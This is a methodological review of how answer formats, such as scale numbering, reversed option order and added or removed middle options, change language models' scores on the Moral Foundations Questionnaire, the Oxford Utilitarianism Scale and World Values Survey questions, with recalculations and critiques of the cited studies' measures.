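Researchers who give language models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) have rarely used the same answer format. Abdulhai and colleagues kept close to the original MFQ-30. Their copy numbers the six options from 0 to 5, although the sample prompt they print lists only the phrases. They score each foundation as the average of its six items. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, number the options from 1 to 6 and add up the answers, so each foundation's score ranges from 6 to 36. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, replaced the MFQ's own options with six degrees of likeness, from 1, "not at all like me", to 6, "very much like me". Aksoy used the five phrases of the MFQ-2 without numbers and scored them from 1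 to 5. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes the original MFQ's scale as 1 to 6, but the form starts at 0.

The table shows what happens to a respondent who chooses the fourth option from the bottom on every item.

| Version | Foundation score | Possible range | Fourth option throughout | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MFQ-30 form | sum of six items | 0 to 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
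| Abdulhai and colleagues | average | 0 to 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Lee and colleagues | average, before centring | 1 to 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Andersen and Dichas | sum of six items | 6 to 36 | 24 | 0.60 |
| Aksoy (MFQ-2) | average | 1 to 5 | 4 | 0.75 |

Normalising works well when two studies differ only in how they number and add up the same options. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on harm on the original form, and the Norwegians in Andersen and Dichas's comparison sample average 26.7 on the same foundation, labelled care in that study. The normalised scores are 0.67 and 0.69, so nearly all of the 6.5-point gap comes from the Norwegian scale starting at 1 instead of 0.

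Normalising helps much less across different questionnaires. GPT-4o-mini scored 4.90 on care in Aksoy's English version, or 0.98 after normalising, and Gemma 4 scored 33.0 in Norwegian, or 0.90. These figures don't show that GPT-4o-mini puts more weight on care, because the two models answered different statements in different languages, and the options between the endpoints have different meanings. Lee and colleagues' likeness scale suits a statement such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" reasonably well, but the relevance items are fragments such as "Whether or not someone was cruel", which nobody can sensibly call "very much like me".

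### Formats that replace the scale

Some researchers did not use a graded scale, which may make normalising impossible. In *MoralBench*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models only whether they agreed or disagreed with each statement. If people gave a statement an average rating of H on a scale from 0 to 5, a model scores H for agreeing and 5 − H for disagreeing. When H is 2.73, for example, the only possible scores are 2.73 and 2.27. Normalising these as points on a scale from 0 to 5 would give 0.55 and 0.45, so complete acceptance and complete rejection would look almost the same.

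The rule can also give a model a higher score for rejecting a foundation. People gave the purity item "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural" an average of 2.15, so a model that disagrees with it scores 2.85 and one that agrees scores 2.15. The five models that Ji and colleagues tested have foundation totals between 8.8 and 13.3, but these totals measure how often a model takes the side most people lean towards, not how much weight it gives to purity or loyalty.

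Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi, a model that the research institute AllenAI trained to judge descriptions of behaviour. Delphi classifies its input as good, bad or discretionary, so it cannot express degrees. The researchers therefore turned each relevance item into ten separate judgements, gave one point for each output that supported the foundation and half a point for each neutral one, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

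The agreement items were harder to score because Delphi accepted all the original statements and rejected almost all their direct negations, which would have given every foundation nearly the same score. Fraser and colleagues therefore added milder opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", and measured how consistently Delphi rejected them. Care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. That ranking depends partly on how Delphi responds to qualifying words like "rarely" and "sometimes", which people filling in the MFQ don't see.

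In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Hämmerl and colleagues scored shortened MFQ statements without asking models for answers. They used a "moral direction", a line through a model's internal representations that separates approved from disapproved behaviour. Shortening reversed the meaning of many relevance items, so they multiplied those scores by −1. Some of the remaining items got negative scores, which have no counterpart on the MFQ, even though the researchers expected some agreement.

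### Prompts and translations as part of the format

Abdulhai and colleagues' prompt included a completed example, "The sky is blue", whose relevance label they varied. Their figures suggest that this was a necessary precaution. They report using a temperature of zero, so most of the variation in a model's answers to the same item probably comes from the label. On the first ten items, the standard deviation for the GPT-3 version DaVinci2 ranged from 0.45 to 1.17 steps. The later DaVinci3 never changed its answer on five of these items, but its standard deviation exceeded 1.1 steps on three others.

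The published scores are based on majority answers, which hide this variation. When a majority answer changes by one step, the foundation's average moves by 0.167, which is large compared with some of the differences Abdulhai and colleagues interpret. By their distance measure, PaLM is closest to conservative Koreans, at 0.900, followed by moderate Koreans, at 0.933. Moderates could come first if a single answer moved by one option.

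In Aksoy's comparison of languages, the answer phrases may also affect the scores, because they are translated along with the statements. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower in Spanish than in English on all six foundations, by 1.1 points on average, and so did GPT-4o-mini, by 0.6 points. Aksoy attributes differences between languages to culture and training data, but we would also expect lower scores on every foundation if the Spanish phrases for the upper options sounded stronger than the English ones. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that keeps the Spanish statements and rewords only the options.

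The prompt also forbids "any negative sentences about the subject". The lowest option, "Does not describe me at all", is the only one that contains a negative, so this rule may have steered models away from it. The rule can't have excluded the option entirely, since Llama 3.1 averaged 1.33 on equality in Arabic.

Lee and colleagues considered whether making a model choose one of six options creates the consistency they found. They compared the rank order of the values with and without a persona, a short description of a person the model is supposed to be, and found correlations from 0.90 to 0.98. However, both conditions used the same forced choice, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of the format. Another of their comparisons gives a useful benchmark for judging the size of format effects. When they changed only the order of the MFQ items, the centred harm score fell from 0.60 to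 0.14, and harm moved from first place to second, behind purity.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in six versions

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) seems to contain the fullest comparison of answer scales on a moral questionnaire. It uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane and colleagues published in 2018 to measure how far people accept utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Five of the scale's nine statements measure impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, even at great cost to oneself. One of them says that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good, for instance by torturing an innocent person to prevent a deadly bombing.

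Respondents answer from 1 to 7, but the original instruction describes only 1 (strongly disagree), 4 (neither agree nor disagree) and 7 (strongly agree). People understand that 2, 3, 5 and 6 lie in between. Marraffini and colleagues considered this instruction unsuitable for language models, which are sensitive to the options a prompt mentions explicitly, and wrote six new prompts that spell out all seven.

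Two of the six prompts give the answer options only as phrases, one from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" and the other in reverse. The other four add numbers and cover every combination of listing order and numbering direction, so the design can separate the effects of order and direction and also show the effect of adding numbers. All six have seven options, including a neutral midpoint, so the design does not test the effect of changing the scale length or removing the midpoint.

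To check whether the prompts mattered, Marraffini and colleagues gave one statement to GPT-3.5 ten times with each prompt, at a temperature of zero. They then applied a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers together and asks whether some prompts have higher ranks than chance would explain. With N answers in total, the statistic is

H = (N − 1) · (variation in ranks between prompts) / (total variation in ranks).

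The paper reports H = 14.73 and p = 0.022, and concludes that the prompts bias the answers. That p-value is correct for a comparison of seven groups, but the paper mentions only six variations, which would give about 0.012. The original instruction may have been the seventh group. The result is significant either way.

H also gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Dividing it by the number of answers minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that lay between prompts. For six prompts with ten answers each, this is 14.73 / 59 = 0.25, or about a quarter. For seven prompts, it is 0.21. The rest lay between repeated answers to the same prompt, even though the temperature was zero. In the main experiment, the models had to copy out the statement and reason about it before answering. If they did so here too, tiny numerical differences could have grown as the models generated text.

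The test found evidence of an effect, but only for one statement and one model. It does not show which prompts differed from each other, or whether the order, the numbers or the wording caused the difference. GPT-3.5 scored each answer by converting it into a level of agreement from 1 to 7. If it sometimes misread an answer of 2 on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement, some of the difference between prompts came from the scoring.

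### What the averaged scores show

As a remedy, Marraffini and colleagues averaged the answers to all six prompts. They tested 15 models from seven companies and institutes, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, at a temperature of 0.5. Each model responded to nine statements ten times with each prompt, giving 540 answers per model. They discarded five of the 30 averages (two per model) because the answers varied too much, which left 14 scores for impartial beneficence and 11 for instrumental harm.

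The comparison group of 282 people averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm. Eleven of the 14 models scored higher than people on beneficence, up to 6.14 for Gemma 1.1 7B. Ten of the 11 scored lower than people on harm, down to 1.53 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every model with two usable scores ranked beneficence above harm, though Claude 3 Opus did so by only 0.16. Marraffini and colleagues also wrote 90 more statements with GPT-4's help and tested them on nine models. Most scores stayed within a point of the originals.

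The contrast between the two groups of statements had also appeared when Fraser and colleagues rewrote the same scale for Delphi as pairs of actions, one right and one wrong from a utilitarian point of view. Delphi's verdicts were favorable for all the actions that served impartial beneficence and for none that required instrumental harm. They were less clear for actions phrased as omissions. For example, Delphi labeled torturing an innocent person as wrong but did not label refusing to torture as right.

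The paper does not report how far the scores moved from one prompt to another, but the standard deviations set an upper limit. If half the prompts raised a model's answers by b and the other half lowered them by b, the standard deviation would be at least b. GPT-4's standard deviation on beneficence is 0.96, so a shift of this kind could not exceed about one point in either direction. The actual shift is probably much smaller, because differences among the five statements and random variation between runs also add to the standard deviation.

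### Where averaging fails

Averaging works perfectly against a bias that is equal and opposite in the two directions. If a liking for high numbers adds b to a score c in the usual direction, it subtracts b after recoding in the reversed one, and

((c + b) + (c − b)) / 2 = c.

A pull toward the middle behaves differently. Suppose a share m of the answers goes to the neutral option, 4, whatever the statement says. The score is then

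(1 − m) · c + 4m

in both directions, and so is the average. With m at 0.3, a true score of 2 becomes 2.6 and a true score of 6 becomes 5.4. The strong rejection of instrumental harm can't be a product of this pull, which would have made the rejection look weaker than it was. Scores close to 4 are harder to read. Llama 3 70B's 4.01 on beneficence may reflect neutrality, a habit of choosing the middle, or opposite answers that cancel out.

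The limit on variation excludes only some of these cases. A model that always chose 7 would score 7 and 1 in the two directions, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The five discarded averages had standard deviations of 2.28 or more, so this model would have been discarded too. A model that always chose 5 would score 5 and 3, which also average 4, but its standard deviation would be 1, so it would pass as a consistent, neutral respondent. The researchers might detect it if they looked at the phrase-only prompts separately.

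Averaging scores from the usual and reversed scales can make a good score worse. Suppose a model answers correctly on the usual scale but overlooks the reversal in 40% of its answers on the reversed scale. A true score of 2 stays at 2 on the usual scale but becomes 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 6 = 3.6 on the reversed one. The average is 2.8, which is further from the true score than the result from the usual scale alone.

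Reversing the scale does not remove agreement bias, which raises the score on all nine statements. The smaller models in the benchmark fit this pattern. Gemma 1.1 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B average 5.70 on beneficence and 3.12 on harm, while the larger Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B average 4.11 and 2.07. Marraffini and colleagues describe the stronger endorsement of beneficence as an effect of model size. Since the smaller models also accept more instrumental harm, some of the difference may come from a greater readiness to agree with any statement. That readiness is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because Gemma 1.1 7B has the highest beneficence score of any model but averages only 2.42 on harm.

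### Reversing the MFQ's own scale

Andersen and Dichas ran an experiment of this kind on the MFQ itself, and it may be the only one. A short literature search found no study that compares a language model's scores on the original MFQ with its scores on a version that has a different number of options, reworded options or an added midpoint, though one may exist.

The paper gave six models the Norwegian MFQ-30 one item at a time, with 1 as the lowest rating and then with 1 as the highest, and computed expected scores from the probabilities of the six digits. It describes the change both as flipping the digits and as changing the order in which the labels are listed, so a difference between the two runs could come from the reversed numbering or from the order of the labels.

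Their main measure is the distance between a model's five foundation scores, x, and the average μ of 1,282 Norwegian respondents:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Σ contains the variances and covariances of the human scores, so a difference counts for less in directions where people themselves vary a lot. Reversing the scale cut d² by about half, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. The paper's main subject is whether a persona can bring models closer to Norwegians. Its main persona, an adult Norwegian survey respondent, reduced d² by 44% for Gemma 4 and 62% for Qwen3-14B, so reversing the scale had about as large an effect as the persona.

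Gemma 4's published care score was 34.7 with the scale in the usual direction and 33.0 averaged over both directions, so it must have been about 31.3 with the scale reversed. By the same calculation, fairness fell from 34.7 to about 31.9. Both drops are roughly half a step per item. The gap between these two foundations and the other three was 11.0 points in the usual direction and about 11 in the average, so loyalty, authority and purity probably fell by similar amounts. If reversing the scale had pulled answers toward the middle, the gap would have narrowed. The pattern looks more like a preference for high numbers or for a position in the list, which mainly changed the overall level of the scores and preserved the largest difference between foundations.

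The paper doesn't give separate foundation scores for Qwen3-14B, but the three values of d² are enough to calculate how far its profile moved. If f, r and m stand for the usual direction, the reversed one and the average profile, the squared distance between the two runs is

D² = 2d²(f) + 2d²(r) − 4d²(m).

Gemma 4's two runs are a distance (D) of about 1.4 apart, and its average profile is 1.9 from the Norwegian mean (d² = 3.65). Qwen3-14B's two runs are about 1.3 apart, and its average profile is 2.5 from the Norwegian mean (d² = 6.26). For both models, the distance between runs is more than half the distance from the Norwegian mean.

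A third model, Qwen3-8B, often failed Andersen and Dichas's attention check when the scale was reversed. The check uses the MFQ's two control items. To pass, a model has to give a low rating to the relevance of being good at math and a high one to the statement that it is better to do good than bad. Qwen3-8B passed with a probability of 99% in the usual direction and about 30% in the reversed one. Andersen and Dichas take this as a sign that its answers depend on the digits instead of the labels. But if the labels had had no effect, its probability of passing would have dropped to 1% or less, so its answers must have followed them some of the time. With the Norwegian persona in the prompt, it passed the reversed check with a probability of about 98%. A model's ability to use a reversed scale may therefore depend on parts of the prompt unrelated to the scale.

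Andersen and Dichas averaged the two directions only for the two models that passed both checks, and they warn that the average is wrong if the bias is not symmetrical. The attention check also matters because answers unrelated to the questions can produce an average close to the human one. A model that answered 5 to every item would score 30 on each foundation in the usual direction and 12 in the reversed one, for an average of 21. That is within about a point of the Norwegian respondents' averages on loyalty (21.6), authority (22.0) and purity (20.0).

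## World Values Survey questions with reversed options and an added or removed middle option

The PVQ and MFQ experiments reversed the answer scale but never added or removed a middle option. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, made both changes to the same questions, so their effects can be compared. The 62 questions come from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values repeated about every five years. They cover ten topics, including trust in other people, confidence in institutions and whether various acts are morally justifiable. The researchers did not combine the answers into scores for particular values, so their results are only indirect evidence about value profiles.

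The study covered nine models released up to 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four small models from the Phi, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Each model answered every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered forms, for a total of 167,400 interviews. Some alterations kept the answer scale and instead introduced typing errors, synonyms or a paraphrase of the question, which helps in judging how large the effects of the scale are.

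The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write a middle option, such as "Neutral", for each question with an even number of options, and checked the results by hand. They deleted the middle option from questions with an odd number. The percentages in the paper's breakdown by scale length fit 18 questions with three options, 25 with four, six with five and 13 with ten. That means 38 questions gained a middle option and 24 lost one.

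### What counts as an unchanged answer

Rupprecht and colleagues compare the 25 answers to an altered question with the 25 answers to the original. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If pₖ is the share of the original answers that went to option k, and qₖ is the share after the change, then

D = Σₖ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ).

They call a response fully robust when D is zero and report the share of questions with fully robust responses. A question counts as changed if even one of the 25 answers differs.

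A model can fail this test even if nobody changes the prompt. Suppose it chooses one option 98% of the time and another 2% of the time. Two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt would then contain the same number of each answer in only 46% of cases. With a 90/10 split, they would match in 19% of cases, and with a 50/50 split, in 11%. Rupprecht and colleagues don't report results from repeating the original prompt, which would have shown how often each model fails by chance.

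Chance matters most for the smallest models. On the ten-point questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi, Mistral and Yi gave the same answer to the original prompt practically every time. Their entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all the answers agree, was 0.00. Llama-3.2-1B had an entropy of 1.94, so its answers would rarely have matched exactly on a second run of the same prompt. The unchanged share is therefore roughly the share of questions on which the four steady models kept the same answer, but it is a very poor measure of how the answer scale affects Llama-3.2-1B.

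The measure also ignores the size of a change, so a move from 8 to 9 counts as much as a move from 1 to 10. *The Generation Gap* (2024), a study of age bias in the values of language models, suggests how much this matters. Eight versions of the prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of its World Values Survey questions, but for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or one next to it.

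### Reversing the options compared with changing the middle

The table gives the percentage of questions with unchanged answers for the two scale changes and, for comparison, for two other alterations.

| Model | "Don't know" removed | Middle option added or removed | Options reversed | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73 | 60 | 50 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 27 | 8 | 15 |
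| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76 | 55 | 69 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81 | 45 | 53 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | 81 | 53 | 68 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 45 | 32 | 44 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 68 | 55 | 47 | 29 |
| Average | 54 | 40 | 37 | 35 |

For six of the nine models, reversing the options changed more answers than adding or removing a middle option. The middle option mattered more for Gemini, Phi and Mistral, which are three of the four steady models, for which the measure is easiest to interpret. On average, reversing the options, adding or removing a middle option, and paraphrasing the question were about equally disruptive.

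Making two changes at once can alter more answers than either change alone. Gemini kept 69% of its answers when the options were reversed and 53% when the question was reworded, but only 24% when the researchers did both. If the two changes had acted independently, it would have kept about 37%.

Removing the "don't know" option changed Llama-3.3-70B's distribution of answers on 27% of the original questions, even though the model had never chosen that option. Part of this change is probably chance, since the model's answers varied slightly between runs. Still, it is a reason to treat the 50% of questions whose answers changed when the options were reversed as an upper limit on the share affected by the reversal itself.

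The comparison between the two scale changes also depends on the length of the original scale. These are averages over the nine models:

| Options in the original | Questions | Unchanged after reversal | Change to the middle | Unchanged after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 35% | removed, leaving 2 | 28% |
| 4 | 25 | 39% | added, making 5 | 57% |
| 5 | 6 | 32% | removed, leaving 4 | 41% |
| 10 | 13 | 40% | added, making 11 | 23% |

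Of these changes, adding a middle option to a four-point scale disrupted the answers least, and adding one to a ten-point scale disrupted them most. When a middle option was removed, any model that had chosen it had to choose another answer, whatever its leaning. That can't explain the result on the ten-point questions, where every original option was still available.

Part of the explanation may be how the researchers calculated the divergence. A new middle option on a four-point scale takes the number 3, which moves "not very important" from 3 to 4. A model that chooses "not very important" both times therefore gives a different number for the same answer. The researchers report that they compared the distributions of answer labels, but not whether they first matched the old labels to the new ones. If they compared the bare numbers, the study overstates the effect of adding a middle option.

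For the ten-point questions, there may be no correct way to match answers on the original scale with answers on the eleven-point version. An 8 normalises to 0.78 on a scale from 1 to 10, but on a scale from 1 to 11 an 8 normalises to 0.70 and a 9 to 0.80. Neither equals 0.78, so the 23% probably includes some changes that reflect only the new numbering.

### Two descriptions of the reversal

According to the paper's main text, reversing a scale from "1: Very important" to "5: Not important" produces one from "1: Not important" to "5: Very important". That would reverse both the listing order and the direction of the numbering. But a reversed list in an appendix keeps each number with its phrase, running from "4=Not important at all" to "1=Very important", so only the listing order changes. "Don't know" moves from its usual place at the bottom to the top.

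Reversing the options greatly changed the share of "don't know" answers, which suggests that "don't know" did move to the top, as in the printed list. This makes it more likely that the rest of that list, including the numbers, is also accurate. The share of "don't know" answers is the paper's figure for all non-responses minus the invalid replies. Under reversal, it fell from 18.8% to 1.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29.0% to 6.0% for Qwen. On the paraphrased questions, it fell from 25.8% to 1.7% for Yi and from 20.6% to zero for Gemini. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 8.5% to 24.8% on the original wording.

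*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for the other description. It presents a software package from the same group for giving questionnaires to models, and it uses the renumbered example to describe the package's reversal function. The printed list is probably the better guide to the 2025 experiment, but only the code that built the prompts could settle it. The results measure position bias if the numbers stayed with their words, but a preference for certain numbers could have contributed if the options were renumbered.

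### The pull of the last option

To measure position bias, Rupprecht and colleagues compared how often each model chose the option that normally comes first with how often it chose that option when it came last. All nine models chose it more often in last place. The increase was 2,027% for Llama-3.1-8B, 189% for Yi, 118% for Llama-3.3-70B, 100% for Phi and 82% for Qwen. It was much smaller for Gemini (27%), Llama-3.2-3B (25%), Mistral (15%) and Llama-3.2-1B (5%). With 1,550 answers per condition, a 5% increase could easily be due to chance, although the researchers call the effect significant for every model.

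The figure for Llama-3.1-8B means that the model chose the first option 21 times as often, but the ratio is so large partly because the model rarely chose that option originally. Given the range of the paper's chart, the percentage fits only three pairs of counts: 11 to 234, 22 to 468, or 33 to 702. The model therefore chose the first option in at most about 2% of its original answers.

A difference in shares is more useful for judging the effect on scores. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a share q of the answers goes to the last option whatever the question says, and that s is the share of the remaining answers that choose a particular option on its content. That option's share of all answers is

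(1 − q) · s when it comes first, and (1 − q) · s + q when it comes last.

The difference between the two is q. For Llama-3.1-8B, the three possible pairs of counts give a q of 0.14, 0.29 or 0.43. Yi gave the same answer in all 25 runs on the ten-point questions. If it also did so on the other questions, its counts must be multiples of 25, and the only pair that fits is 225 and 650, which gives a q of 0.27.

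A bias of that size would have a large effect on a value questionnaire. If it were equally strong for every value, reversing the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6 would shift every raw score by 5q, or almost 1.4 points. Mistral's 15% increase corresponds to a q of only 0.03 or 0.06, which would shift scores by at most 0.3 points. These estimates are rough because some answers that moved to the last option had previously been "don't know". Models may also rely less on position in the PVQ, because it gives them a detailed portrait of a person and asks about likeness instead of importance or trust.

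A preference for the last option is the opposite of what Yan and colleagues found in American election surveys, where people slightly favoured whatever came first. Survey researchers do find recency in interviews where people hear the options read out. Rupprecht and colleagues compare the models with those respondents. The comparison describes the pattern without explaining it, since a model has the whole list available when it answers. Other studies had already found that order matters, including Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, and Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*

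Rupprecht and colleagues used a single prompt, which told the model to pick one of the options and reply only with its label, because models rarely gave a valid answer without such pressure. The prompt left no room for written reasoning before the answer, which Marraffini and colleagues required on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Such reasoning might weaken the tendency to choose the last option. Most of the models were also small, even for 2024. The larger ones were generally steadier, but Llama-3.3-70B still chose the same option more than twice as often when it came last.

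### The pull of the middle

For each model, Rupprecht and colleagues also measured how far the average answer was from the centre of the scale, with and without a middle option. All nine models' average answers were 0.16 to 0.53 points closer to the centre with five options, including a middle one, than with four. This comparison is the most relevant to the PVQ and the MFQ-30, which offer a similar number of options and have no neutral midpoint.

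The pull towards the centre is probably stronger than these figures show. Adding a middle option to a four-point scale moves its centre from 2.5 to 3, which leaves each of the original options half a point further from the centre. An answer of 1, for example, goes from 1.5 points away to 2. A model that ignored the new option could therefore appear to move up to half a point away from the centre, but all nine models moved towards it.

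The results were less uniform on the other scales. Two options were compared with three, and ten with eleven. In both comparisons, six models were closer to the centre when there was a middle option and three were further away. On the shorter scales, the three exceptions moved outwards by less than half a point, which could happen with no change in their answers. On the longer scales, Phi moved outwards by 1.60 points and Llama-3.2-1B by 0.78, so these two probably gave more extreme answers. Qwen moved inwards by 2.28 points.

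Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that the middle option becomes more important as scales get longer. This is true of the larger models in raw points, but Gemini shows the opposite pattern when its shifts are measured relative to the length of the scale. With a middle option, Gemini's scores were 0.33 points closer to the centre on the shortest scales, 0.47 on the four- and five-point scales and 1.11 on the longest. Divided by the range of the scale with the middle option, these shifts are 0.17, 0.12 and 0.11.

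As further evidence, Kreutner and colleagues report that six of the nine models (67%) chose the middle option more often than they would at random on five-point scales, and eight (89%) did so on eleven-point scales. But this test is easier to pass on a longer scale, because random choice would put 33% of answers in the middle of a three-point scale, 20% in the middle of a five-point scale and 9% in the middle of an eleven-point scale. A model that chose the middle 25% of the time on all three would fail on the three-point scale, pass on the five-point scale and pass easily on the eleven-point scale.

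Repeated answers may also have made the test too easy to pass. Suppose a model chooses the middle option on three of the 13 eleven-point questions and answers every question the same way in all 25 runs. Counting every run separately gives 75 middle answers, compared with about 30 expected by chance, which looks overwhelming. Counting each question once gives three out of 13, and random choice would produce at least that many about 11% of the time.

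### Whether longer scales are less stable

When the answer options were reversed, models kept their original answers slightly more often on ten-point questions (40% on average) than on four-point questions (39%). The paper recommends shorter scales because models reproduced their original answers less often on longer ones, but the averages for reversal don't show this pattern. Llama-3.3-70B kept 69% of its answers on ten-point questions and 60% on four-point questions, and Gemini kept 92% and 44%. The results for Mistral, Qwen and Yi fit the recommendation better, with Yi keeping 38% of its answers on ten-point questions and 64% on four-point questions.

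The larger models may be stable because numbers carry more of the meaning on a ten-point scale. This explanation works only if each number kept its meaning when the options were reversed, so that a model could give the same answer without paying much attention to their order.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of scale length because the four-point and ten-point questions ask about different things, and a model's answers may lean strongly one way on one topic and hardly at all on another. To test length, the researchers would have had to ask the same question with four options and again with ten. They changed the number of options on a given question only by adding or removing a middle option.

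### How the questions and options are presented

Kreutner and colleagues collected more than 40 million simulated survey answers in two experiments. In the first, ten models answered as 7,530 participants in an American election survey, rating their feelings towards 16 groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. The models received the questions in separate conversations, one after another in the same conversation, or all together in a single prompt.

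The researchers compared the simulated answers with the real ones using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the answers in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Using a single prompt instead of separate conversations reduced the distance from 14.73 to 13.56 points for Llama-3.3-70B, or about 8%, and from 27.52 to 18.15 for Llama-3.2-1B. For the smallest Gemma model, the distance rose from 16.39 to 17.62.

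Llama-3.3-70B improved most on the question about feelings towards gays and lesbians. When the prompt included the other questions, its answers shifted towards the middle of the scale, which brought them closer to those of the real participants. How often a model uses a neutral midpoint can therefore depend on whether the questions appear in the same prompt. Among the value studies, Rozen and colleagues put the whole PVQ-RR into one prompt, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues asked the MFQ items separately.

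In the second experiment, the researchers simulated 32 million answers to questions about political attitudes from two American and two German surveys. They listed the options as plain phrases or with an index label in front of each, in the usual or reversed order. They used a regression to estimate how each format affected the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the human one. Compared with plain phrases in the usual order, the other three formats changed this distance by at most 0.037. The only statistically significant effects were increases of 0.022 to 0.035, all in formats with index labels.

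These effects look small beside the shifts Rupprecht and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. Reversing the options can move some answers closer to human answers and others further away, and the regression averages over ten models, so the match with people may barely change even though many individual answers do.

The method of obtaining an answer made a larger difference. Reading the probabilities of the first token, instead of having the model choose an option, increased the distance by 0.147 and 0.194 on the German surveys, but changed it by less than 0.05 on the American ones. Contreras found almost perfect agreement between probabilities and repeated answers, but used a single five-option scale and questions about the models' own behaviour. Researchers who change both the method and the answer scale could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

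## Global opinion questions and job applications with changed direction, labels and length

Rupprecht and colleagues counted how many answers changed when they reversed the options, but didn't measure how far the answers moved. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured this in *Randomness, Not Representation* and compared the size of the shift with the differences between countries. They wanted to know whether a model's "cultural alignment", meaning how closely its answers match those of people from a particular culture, is a property of the model or a result of how researchers ask the questions.

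They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at temperature zero. The models answered opinion questions from international surveys and, in separate experiments, rated cover letters for job applications. Neither task produces a value profile as the PVQ does, although some of the survey questions are about values, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life.

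### Reversed options and replies in words

The opinion questions come from Global Opinion QA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Khan and colleagues chose 180 questions with graded answers and complete data for 15 countries, including Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and Turkey. For the format experiment, they kept only those with four options, so they used at most 180 questions.

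In the paper's example, the usual list runs from 1, "Very important", to 4, "Not at all important", and the model has to reply with only the number. The reversed list runs from 1, "Not at all important", to 4, "Very important". Because the numbers still go from 1 to 4 down the page, the reversal changes both the order of the answers and whether a higher number means more or less important. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

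The other variation keeps the usual list but asks for the exact text of the option instead of its number. Since the numbers stay in the prompt, this tests the effect of the reply's form, not of numeric labels. The form could matter because models seem to favour some phrases over others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which also used World Values Survey questions, found that models preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and gave less weight to "rather important" regardless of its meaning. A model that avoids "rather important", the second option in Khan and colleagues' example, might choose 2 when it replies with a number but a different option when it has to write out the words.

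If dᵢ is the change in the normalised answer to question i, after any recoding, and N is the number of questions, the paper's two measures are

A = (1/N) Σᵢ |dᵢ| and M = |(1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ|.

A is the average size of a change in an answer, regardless of direction, as a fraction of the scale's range. M is the change in the model's average answer across all questions. One step on a four-point scale is a third of the range, so if half the answers go up one step and half go down one step, A is 0.333 and M is 0.

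Khan and colleagues report significant shifts in the individual answers of all five models. The overall average often moved by more than 0.114, which they give as the standard deviation between countries.

M would reach 0.114 if about a third of the questions moved one step in the same direction and the rest stayed unchanged. It would also reach 0.114 if 11.4% of the answers went to the last option regardless of the question, because reversing the list would then move the average by that amount. This position bias is less than half the bias estimated for Yi from Rupprecht and colleagues' data.

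### What the weighting does

For comparisons between two conditions, the paper defines the effect size as a "weighted mean difference":

WMD = |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average answers in the two conditions, and w₁ and w₂ are the conditions' shares of all the answers. If both conditions have the same number of answers, both weights are 0.5 and the WMD is half the actual difference between the averages. The paper doesn't make clear whether its chart of overall shifts uses this formula. If it does, a plotted value of 0.114 represents an actual shift of 0.228, and the effects of format are twice as large relative to the yardstick as they appear.

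The formula gives the wrong result when the conditions have different numbers of valid answers. Suppose the average is 0.6 in both, but 55% of the valid answers come from one condition and 45% from the other. The WMD is then 0.06, when it should be zero. Refusals can create such an imbalance. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which tested 30 versions of each prompt, the model AceGPT-7B refused some survey questions only when the prompt had a certain tone.

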